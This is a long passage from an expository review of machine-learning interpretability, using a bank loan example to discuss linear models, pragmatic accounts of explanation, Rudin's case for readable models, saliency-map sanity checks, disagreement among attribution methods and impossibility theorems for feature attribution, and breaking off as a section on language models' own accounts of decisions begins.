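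Even a short weighted sum can be misleading. Suppose the bank adds monthly salary to a formula that already contains annual income, and that everyone's income is simply twelve times their monthly salary. These three rules are then identical:

2 × income

1 × income + 12 × monthly salary

5 × income − 36 × monthly salary

Every applicant gets the same score from all three, but someone reading the last one would think that the bank penalises high salaries. Real features seldom duplicate each other exactly, but they often overlap enough to cause a milder version of this problem. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive weight if it leaves out age, because old people are both more vulnerable and more likely to be vaccinated. Adding age to the model may turn the weight negative.

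These examples show that a model is not interpretable just because it is linear. Simplicity still helps, since the three-factor formula is easier to follow than a network. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, adds that whether a model is interpretable depends on what we want to know about it. A linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but it does not explain which processes in the world its predictions depend on. People, by contrast, can often explain their actions by referring to how the world works, although nobody can read the calculation in their heads.

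### Whether other methods would do

*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a 2020 paper of the same name by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who doubts that the concept of interpretability deserves so much attention. Krishnan argues that defining an interpretable system as one that people can understand does not help much, because it leaves open whether they should understand the prediction, the model's inner workings, or the justification for the result. Describing the path through a neural network gives only the causes, like describing how your neurons are firing when someone asks for your reasons. Until the concept is clearer, nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as using few features, captures it.

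Krishnan's second argument is that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve those goals. A bank can look for discrimination by comparing refusal rates between groups, and for errors by testing the model on past loans. It can discourage unjustified reliance on the model by telling staff which kinds of applicant it has not been tested on. If the bank assumes from the start that the problem is a lack of interpretability, it may overlook these methods. Krishnan accepts that this is not a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

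Medical ethicists have had a similar dispute. Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed adding "explicability" to the four traditional principles of doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) supports the addition, but reports critics' objection that the other four principles already cover everything explicability requires.

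The philosopher Alex John London argues for testing over explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. As Grote (2023) explains in *The Allure of Simplicity*, London concluded in 2019 that hospitals should judge AI systems as they judge other treatments, preferably through randomised trials, and that a system's opacity does not matter if its benefit has been proved.

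Grote objects that trial results for drugs carry over to new settings better than those for models. A model that detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists during training could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. Many models that appeared to detect Covid-19 accurately from chest X-rays were relying on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A trial also measures average performance, so a doctor cannot learn from it when to overrule the system for a particular patient. But Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places.

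The pneumonia model is a good test of the two positions. London points out that it correctly predicted who dies under existing care, which is what it had learned to predict. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care without first testing it for that purpose. This is right, but reading the model exposed the fault without harming anyone, whereas a trial could have exposed it only after some asthma patients had received too little treatment.

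*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 publications spanning six years and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend in either direction.

### Tests with people and tests without them

The usual alternatives to interpretability work best for problems that someone has already thought of. A bank that suspects racial discrimination can test for it, but hardly anyone would think of checking whether asthma lowers the predicted risk of death. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) base their account on this point in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, arguing that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, so that nobody can list everything that might go wrong or put every goal into numbers. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty,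 which can be quantified, as when engineers calculate the uncertainty in their estimate of a missile's location.

Explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied a problem thoroughly and tested the system in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim give sorting mail by postcode and systems that prevent aircraft collisions as examples.

They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a person in understandable terms. That alone would not satisfy Krishnan, since "understandable" is as vague as "interpretable". The substance is in their three levels of evaluation, which the loan example can illustrate:

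| Level | Who takes part | A test for the bank's explanations | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Refused applicants look for errors in their own files | Expensive, and the result may hold only for this task |
| Human-grounded | Any volunteers, doing a simplified task | Volunteers predict whether the model would accept a slightly different applicant | Success may not carry over to the real task |
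| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Software counts the factors in each explanation | Shorter explanations may not be more useful |

When a system is tested on its real task, Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to compare its explanations with ones that people write. The comparison is demanding because a system's explanation may be better than nothing but worse than a short note from a loan officer. Tests on simplified tasks are cheaper and make it easier to isolate one factor, such as how people cope with explanations when they have little time. Tests without people make most sense once experiments have shown that the property they measure helps people. They may also suit immature methods, or cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

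In 2017 nobody knew which of these substitutes were valid. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with real tasks as its rows, explanation methods as its columns and measured performance in each cell. Researchers could then look for patterns and predict which method would suit a new task. But each cell requires an experiment with real users, so the table would be very expensive to fill. Results at different levels can also conflict. In DARPA's programme, explanations that improved people's written descriptions of a game-playing agent did not reliably help them predict its moves.

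This account answers much of Krishnan's complaint because it replaces a general claim that a model is interpretable with the result of a test that the model could have failed. The evidence should match the claim, so a researcher who says that a method helps doctors has to test it with doctors. Showing that the method produces short rules is not enough.

### Whether complex models are already explainable

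In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher think the confusion comes from treating explanation, understanding and interpretation as the same thing. Philosophers of science have studied explanation since the 1940s, and Erasmus and colleagues apply four of their accounts to neural networks. On these accounts, an explanation may deduce an event from a law and the facts of the case, use statistics to show that the event was probable, trace its causes, or describe the parts of a mechanism and what they do.

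Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies breast density in mammograms and was trained on 41,479 images. To explain one classification by deduction, someone would list the image's pixel values, every weight in the network and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The result follows logically from this list. To explain why the network is usually right, they would cite the training method and data. In clinical use, the network agreed with experts on 90% of images across four categories.

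Since the deduction remains valid however long it is, Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes the explanation of a network harder to understand but never makes the network less explainable. They define interpretation as the activity of turning an explanation into a more understandable one. For example, a network might have learned to output the absolute value of any number, so that −3 becomes 3 and 5 stays 5. For someone who enters only positive numbers, "it returns the number you gave it" is a simpler explanation and exactly true. This is a local interpretation, because it covers only some inputs. Other interpretations are approximations, such as a small decision tree that usually gives the same answer as the network.

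The definition is clear but too easy to satisfy. A bank could send a refused applicant a file with millions of weights and truthfully say that it had explained the decision. The EU Court of Justice has ruled that a complex formula by itself is not enough. Erasmus and colleagues accept that their account lets in many unsatisfying explanations, and rely on interpretation to improve them. But an interpretation succeeds only if it is more understandable, and they acknowledge that this varies from person to person. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist or a patient does not. They therefore still need to specify who the explanation is for.

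### Who is asking, and what they need to work out

Pragmatic accounts start with the audience. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) recommends making understanding the goal, because explanations in science have to be true and Páez thinks true explanations of an opaque model's decisions are generally impossible, partly because training such models involves randomness. Erasmus and colleagues argue more convincingly that randomness affects which weights the model ends up with, but once the weights are fixed, anyone with access can in principle trace the calculation.

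Páez has a better argument, based on how scientists reach understanding. They often use models that are literally false, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". A simple model that imitates a network could likewise help people understand it, even if the imitation is not entirely faithful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that approximations can improve doctors' working knowledge of a system and help them justify their decisions.

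The difficulty is deciding which falsehoods are acceptable. The Austrian credit agency's claim that it gave CK's data "equal weighting" was simple too, and apparently false. Some of the philosophers Páez discusses require the central claims to be true and allow errors elsewhere. That would rule out the agency's account, but someone still has to decide which claims are central.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, give a more exact test, by which a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give them information that lets them draw the conclusions they need for a particular purpose. A person may be right to say "I understand how my fridge works" if they mean only that they can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, the same person may also be right to say that they don't understand it, because now they need to work out how to repair it.

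Before accepting a claim that a system is explainable, we should therefore ask who needs to understand it and why, what they need to work out, what information would let them work it out, and who will provide it. Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a model from a Beijing hospital that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. Its developers wrote that it "also has good interpretability" because it showed the significance of different predictors. That might be enough for a scientist who wants to know which brain measurements are associated with recovery. A doctor advising a family about life support also needs to judge whether the prediction is likely to be wrong for this patient, and a ranking of predictors may not help with that.

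When developers of a tool for detecting sepsis worked with clinicians, they found that the clinicians did not need to know what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. The clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. This bears out Lipton's complaint that researchers often cite doctors' demands without asking doctors what they want.

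Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sorts questions about a system into three kinds, using a framework that the neuroscientist David Marr developed for studying the brain. The questions are what the system does and why, how it does it, and what physically carries it out. For a cash register, the answers are that it adds prices, that it adds digit by digit and carries, and that certain wheels or circuits perform the steps. An applicant usually asks the first kind of question, and a developer looking for a fault often asks the second. The framework helps match an answer to a question, but gives no standard for when the answer is good enough. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, similarly asks what needs explaining and to whom, then which method suits that purpose.

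A weakness of the pragmatic accounts is that whoever claims a system is explainable can choose an easy purpose. A bank might say that its system is explainable because applicants can work out which documents to bring next time. This could be true by Nyrup and Robinson's definition, but it would not help anyone challenge a refusal. They reply that their questions at least make the choice of purpose explicit, so people can argue about it.

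Official principles avoid this problem by applying to every explanation, but they are less precise. *The Right to Explanation in AI* (2025) lists four from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A system should give its reasoning, the recipient should understand that reasoning, the explanation should accurately describe how the system reached its result, and the system should make clear the limits of what it can do. A complete description of a neural network is accurate but unintelligible, and the principles set no limit on how much accuracy a bank may give up to make its explanation understandable.

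### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, a paper they revised in 2025, propose that researchers stop asking whether something is an explanation. A statistic such as an average reduces a large set of data to one or a few numbers. In the same way, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods reduce a complicated function to a short list:

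F(f, D, x) → a few numbers

Here f is the model, D is the distribution of the data and x is the case in question. Measures of accuracy and fairness fit the same pattern. Someone has to establish separately, for each method, whether the numbers are useful to anyone.

Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an *interpretation* if it captures an ordinary idea and its connection to that idea is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this standard because they show what would have to change to get a different result. Feature attributions are supposed to show which features are important, but different methods give very different answers, so they cannot all be capturing the same idea. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, which several mathematicians defined in different ways in the 1930s. Those definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they had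 captured one idea.

Even one method can give two answers, as in the case of the American rules on refusal reasons. For the applicant who scored 29, either length of residence or income ranks first, depending on the comparison group, so there is no single answer to which factor mattered most until someone chooses the group.

Even a statistic with a clear interpretation is easy to misread. A *p*-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, but scientists often take it to be the probability that there is no effect. Similarly, people have assumed that an attribution of zero for race means a model is fair. Bordt and colleagues advise using a fairness measure to find out whether a model is fair, and explanations to find out why it is unfair. Their advice supports Krishnan's second argument, since it replaces interpretability with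 a more direct test wherever one exists.

They also expect most explanations to be useful mainly to experts, as most statistics are. This may be realistic, but a loan applicant is not an expert, and the law requires an explanation they can use. Counterfactuals are an exception, because people can understand them without training. But the answer a counterfactual gives depends on how the bank measures the size of a change, so even a clear question can have more than one answer.

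Bordt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to mechanistic interpretability. Post-hoc methods apply one fixed statistic to any model, whereas researchers who study a network's internals look for a statistic that reveals something about one particular model. These researchers still have to say which concrete question their statistic answers. If a neuron labelled "fox" also responds to the fronts of cars, no one can use the label to predict what the network will do with the next picture.

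Searching through so many components also creates a risk of chance findings. If one in a thousand meaningless neurons appeared to match a given concept by chance, a search through the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL could produce about 300 false matches. Psychologists facing a similar problem began to state their hypotheses before collecting data, use larger samples and correct for the number of comparisons, and researchers who study networks can do the same.

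### What remains of the charge

The charge holds when someone calls a model "interpretable" without saying more, because that claim conveys very little. None of these proposals identifies a single property that makes a model interpretable for every purpose. Grote reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for using interpretable models in important decisions, also thinks a general definition is impossible.

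The charge does not undermine the goals people have in mind when they ask for interpretability. Krishnan is right that some of these goals can be met without interpretation, but an audit can't show an applicant who wants to contest a refusal what went wrong in their own case. Another good reason to look inside a model, or at its individual predictions, is that it may have faults nobody has thought to test for.

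A vague claim of interpretability can be proved wrong once it specifies a purpose, an audience and a test. For example, a bank could claim that nine out of ten refused applicants who receive its explanation can find a wrong debt figure in their file within ten minutes. Researchers could check this and compare those applicants with others who receive only a copy of their data. If both groups do equally well, the explanation has added nothing for this purpose.

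The bank would still have to justify the purpose it chose. For solely automated decisions in the EU, the Court of Justice has largely settled the purpose by requiring explanations that let people contest the result. Passing the test also would not show that the explanation is faithful. A letter that gives the applicant's debt as the reason may lead them to the typing error even if the model never used debt.

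## Whether an explanation added afterwards can be true to the model

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a neural network and explains each refusal with LIME or SHAP. The applicant learns why the bank refused the loan only if the method accurately describes what the network did. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such descriptions must sometimes be wrong, and that people should use models they can read when a decision has serious consequences. The strength of her argument depends on how much accuracy readable models lose and how well post-hoc methods perform in tests.

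### Why a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong

If an explanation always matched the model, it would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore depart from the model somewhere. Rudin considers a simple model that agrees with an opaque one 90% of the time. The simple model is wrong about the opaque one in one case in ten, and people who receive its explanations cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

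The errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that LIME is less faithful for minority groups whose cases lie where the line between approval and refusal is complicated, for instance where several credit risks combine. LIME's weighted sum is a poor approximation there. A good average faithfulness score could then hide bad explanations for the people most likely to need them.

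The bank can check that both models reach the same decision on each applicant, but two models can agree on every decision while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret risk score that US courts use when deciding bail and parole. The news organisation ProPublica built a weighted sum to explain the scores, found that the sum depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race may reproduce scores that were calculated without it. Rudin would call such formulas "summaries of predictions", because they show trends in the results without showing how the model produced them.

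An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps of the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. The maps show which part of the picture the network used, but not why it classified that part as a dog.

Rudin's main argument is sound for methods such as LIME that put a simpler model in place of the original. It does not cover every post-hoc explanation, because a statement can be incomplete without being false. "With £5,500 more income, we would have approved the loan" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it is exactly true if the bank has run the changed application through the model and the model approved it. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals, which Barocas and colleagues also raise, is instead that the bank does not know which change would be easiest for the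 applicant.

Opaque models cause practical problems that an explanation does not remove. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, but they may not know this because they can't see which factors the score uses.

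### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Rudin disputes the idea behind DARPA's chart, that readable models are generally less accurate. An algorithm called CORELS learned these rules from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
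- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. The list may still be unfair, because it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those who have never committed an offence, but anyone who reads it can see that rule and object to it.

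CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS can't try every possible list because there are far too many, but mathematical shortcuts let it find the best one for Broward County in under a minute. Building a readable model usually takes more computing and more expert time than building an opaque one, but Rudin thinks the extra work is justified when a mistake could keep someone in prison.

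The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. A 2018 competition run by the American credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. FICO told entrants to build an opaque model that predicts whether borrowers will default, and then to explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as opaque ones on FICO's data. A team that included Rudin won a prize with an additive model, which calculates each feature's contribution separately and then adds the contributions together.

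Rudin has a general reason to expect such results. When data are limited, many different models are usually about equally accurate, and Rudin calls these models the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this as a hypothesis, supported by the fact that very different algorithms often perform alike on the same data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

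Later figures point the same way. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained several models in order to compare explanations of them, and report how accurate each was:

| Model | Predicting a defendant's COMPAS risk group | Predicting credit risk in German records |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
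| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

The weighted sum matches or beats the neural network on both tasks. But the credit test involved only 200 people, so a gap of four percentage points is eight people and could easily be chance. A weighted sum of 20 features is also harder to read than a list of three rules. These results give no sign that readable models are much less accurate when the data are a table of meaningful features, though they don't show that readable models are better.

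Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models were. The milder rule is easier to defend because organisations would have to measure the accuracy lost by using a readable model instead of assuming it.

### Where no short model will do

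The case for opaque models is strongest when the data are pixels or words. A pixel means nothing on its own, so a rule list about pixels would be unreadable even if accurate. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage in recognising images, and suggests building readable parts into the network.

One such design is the prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of its training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with those of sparrows in the training pictures, and adds up the weighted similarities. The explanation lists these comparisons, which are part of the calculation itself. Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. But only the final stage makes these comparisons. Ordinary neural network layers first turn the picture into the quantities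 compared, so the network may treat two patches as similar for reasons a viewer cannot see.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) pursues the same aim for text. It attributes the weakness of post-hoc methods to ordinary training, which rewards only good predictions and doesn't require a model to calculate in terms that an explanation could later use. Post-hoc methods can still succeed with such a model, but they aren't guaranteed to.

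According to the same work on the Rashomon set, if many models are equally accurate, the features that one of them relies on may be an accident of training, so even a faithful explanation may be arbitrary. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because experts can choose the most readable model. But it also means that a bank might have refused an applicant's loan with one model and approved it with another that was just as accurate.

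Nobody can replace a large language model with a short list of rules. An organisation that needs such a model must explain it with a post-hoc method, redesign part of the network, or avoid using it for decisions that require a full explanation.

### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

A post-hoc explanation should change if the model changes completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do so for networks that classify images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and working backwards. After each stage, they compared the new saliency map with the original.

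Maps of the plain gradient (the effect of a tiny change in each pixel) changed when the weights were randomised, as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map whether the weights were trained or random, and so did its combination with GradCAM. A developer who used either of the last two methods to look for faults would have seen much the same picture for a working network as for a useless one.

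Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After several stages of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in its maps. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the label, lost all relation to those in the original map almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method roughly multiplies the picture by the gradient, so the picture remains visible even if the gradient is noise.

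In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. The failing methods produce pictures much like an edge detector's, and people may take a neat outline of a bird as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

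Follow-up work both supports and limits these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including one related to SHAP, give different results when the network's weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images used. It used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained different networks to recognise one or the other. Guided BackProp passed this test by highlighting the object that determined the label, so its failure in the earlier test does not prove that it is useless everywhere.

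*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of an image model designed to be interpretable change greatly when its weights are random, and takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees. The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights. They could still describe the model wrongly, and for most images nobody has a correct map to compare them with.

### Methods that give different answers

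People often compare several explanation methods when they have no correct answer to check against. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

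The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients. How much the methods disagreed depended on the data. For a neural network that sorts news articles by topic, the researchers compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same position in both lists. On photographs divided into large regions, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). Two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

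Disagreement does not always mean that a method is wrong. Three methods give these results for the three-factor loan formula and the applicant who scored 29:

| | Gradient | Gradient × applicant's value | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +2 | +60 | −10 |
| Years at address | +5 | +5 | −15 |
| Debt | −3 | −36 | −12 |

All nine numbers are correct. The gradient shows how much the score changes with one more unit of each feature, the middle column shows how many points each feature adds or subtracts, and SHAP compares the applicant with the average. Income has a plus sign in two columns because it raises the score, and a minus sign in the third because this applicant earns less than average. Some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured probably also comes from methods correctly measuring different things. The gradient methods they tested fell into two groups, roughly matching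 the first two columns, and agreed only within each group.

But part of the disagreement is probably error. The methods disagreed about as much on neural networks as on weighted sums, or more, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that the methods approximate complex models badly in different ways.

When explanations conflict, practitioners have no good way to tell whether one is wrong or they mean different things. In a second study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations of a network's prediction and said which they would rely on. When they explained their choices, 33% of the answers cited a method's theory or how recently it was published, and 32% said one result fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition defeats the purpose if the explanation is supposed to reveal a model's unexpected behaviour. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary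 rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve disagreements, but that figure comes from 12 of only 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This might help if it makes the models easier to describe. But agreement alone would not show that the explanations are true, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

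### What an attribution cannot reveal

A loan applicant who sees an attribution of −10 for income will probably conclude that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be no better than a random guess. Their theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method with two properties: the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and when features do not interact, each attribution depends only on its own feature.

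A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose two banks score people on income alone, and equal numbers of applicants earn £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000.

| Income | Score at bank A | Score at bank B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 45 | 85 |
| £30,000 | 50 | 50 |
| £40,000 | 85 | 45 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

When a model has only one feature, SHAP attributes the whole difference between an applicant's score and the average score to that feature. An applicant who earns £30,000 therefore gets −10 for income at both banks, even though a pay rise of £10,000 would add 35 points at bank A and subtract 5 at bank B.

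The theorem assumes that the feature can vary within a small range around the applicant's value, and that the comparison data include some people outside that range. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any way near the applicant and follow straight lines elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Someone can then give the attribution any chosen value by changing the model far from the applicant, without altering how it treats people like the applicant. So no rule for reading attributions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether more of a feature would raise or lower the score.

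This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded whether the output rose or fell, and checked whether the attributions had predicted this. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, since they depend only on the model's behaviour near the input being explained. On images, no method did much better than chance.

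The theorem shows that an attribution of zero is just as unreliable, because a model can still respond strongly to the feature. Liu and colleagues, who studied eligibility rules for clinical trials, were therefore not justified in concluding from Shapley values near zero that some rules had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing directly whether a model reacts to a feature, by changing the feature many times and watching the output. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which the model reacts, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate. A bank can usually run its own scoring model that often without difficulty, but an applicant cannot. Despite the theorem, SHAP values correctly state how the difference between the applicant's score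 and the average divides among the features, but the applicant seldom wants to know this.

### When an explanation is informative

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless. "Your score was 29" correctly describes what the model did but tells an applicant who already knows the score nothing new. Günther, Szabados and colleagues therefore ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be, in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025).

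Suppose a bank scores people on income alone and gives 60 points to an applicant who earns £30,000. The applicant knows that the model is a straight line, but many lines pass through that point. If the bank adds that the score rises by 2 points per £1,000 at that income, only one line fits. The applicant then knows the whole model and can work out that an income of £40,000 would score 80.

Now suppose the model follows a straight line only roughly, with tiny, steep ripples along it. The slope at £30,000 depends on where that income falls on a ripple. It might be 2 or −50, and you couldn't tell from either figure how the model scores someone who earns £31,000. The bank's explanation, which again gives the slope, is still correct but no longer informative.

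The formal definition compares two sets of functions. F_predict contains every function that the model could be, given the applicant's score. F_explain contains only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if

R(F_explain) < R(F_predict)

where R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how flexible a set of functions is. To calculate it, one labels randomly chosen cases +1 or −1 at random and sees how well the best function in the set can match the labels, on average. If the functions that remain can fit random labels as well as before, the explanation has ruled out nothing of importance.

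Whether an explanation is informative therefore depends on what the recipient already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | Its slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a limited depth, or the score changes no faster than a known rate and the bank states the new score |
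| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | (Informative for all of these) | Nothing more |

A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest gives information about a whole region, because the model refuses everyone closer to the applicant than that point. The software that banks would use in practice searches for a close approval but does not guarantee that it is the nearest.

SHAP can be uninformative even for additive models, the type that won the prize in FICO's competition. If each feature's contribution can jump up and down without limit, an applicant's SHAP values describe the contributions at one point and give almost no information about nearby points. People can still read such a model if the bank shows them how each feature's contribution changes across that feature's whole range.

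Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable. This goes too far for counterfactuals. An applicant who hears that £5,500 more would have been enough has learned something true and useful about one other application. But they cannot assume that £6,000 would also be enough without a further assurance, which Günther and colleagues' explanation cards are meant to supply. The card for SHAP shows whether similar cases get similar attributions, and whether the attributions are connected to the prediction at all. The second check works only if the features do not interact strongly.

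"Simple" here also includes models that are not readable in Rudin's sense. Researchers have built accurate image classifiers whose slopes change slowly, and the theorem allows informative gradient explanations for them even though nobody could read the networks. However, the theorem shows only that such explanations carry some information, not whether they carry enough to be useful.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

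The people giving explanations so far have had good reason to get them right, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation that the applicant can't challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, argues that post-hoc methods are unsuitable in such cases. The model does not determine a single correct explanation, so the bank can choose one that is hard to contest.

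With the loan formula, for example, a bank that expects complaints about its use of length of residence could report how many points each feature adds or subtracts. That report would list income and debt first and length of residence last, with +5. SHAP would have put length of residence first. The numbers in both reports are correct, so an inspector who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. Researchers have also shown that dishonest providers can make common methods produce misleading explanations, but this bank does not need to manipulate anything.

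This argument is strongest for rankings of importance, where the method largely determines the answer. A law or regulator could reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance. It could also let the applicant choose which changes to test, as Huang and Grote propose. A fixed method may still suit some models badly.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support a real challenge to a result because they have no formal connection to the reasoning behind it. It adds that an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none, since it looks like transparency. That is persuasive for unstable attributions, but the claim about post-hoc explanations in general is too sweeping. A counterfactual that the bank has run through the model does have an exact connection to it, and an applicant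 could use one to show that the bank relied on a wrong debt figure.

### Which claims hold for which models

The evidence supports some statements about an opaque model and not others, so it makes more sense to judge each statement than to judge the method that produced it.

| What the bank tells the applicant | When it is justified |
|---|---|
| "With £5,500 more income, we would have approved you." | For any model, if the bank has run that exact application |
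| "The more you earn, the better your chances." | For a model whose score can only rise with income, or after testing many incomes |
| "Income took 10 points off your score compared with the average." | For any model, if the bank calculates SHAP accurately and names the comparison group, but it does not show what a pay rise would do |
| "Debt was the main reason." | Only if the bank says what it means by "main", since correct methods can rank the factors differently |
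| "Length of residence made no difference." | Only if the bank has varied it and watched the result, because a zero attribution is not enough |
| "This is how the model reached your score." | For a readable model, or for the readable part of a partly readable one |

The last statement is closest to what the EU Court of Justice requires, the procedure and principles "actually applied". For tables of income, debt and similar facts, a bank can often meet this requirement by using a readable model, probably with little loss of accuracy. If the bank keeps a neural network, it should make only statements it has tested by running the network, and say which cases each statement covers.

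## Whether a language model's own account of its decision counts

A bank can give a loan application to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and have it write a refusal letter with reasons. The reasons might be that the applicant's debts are high for their income and that they have moved recently. But a language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, so it may give reasons that are plausible for a refusal but didn't lead to this one.

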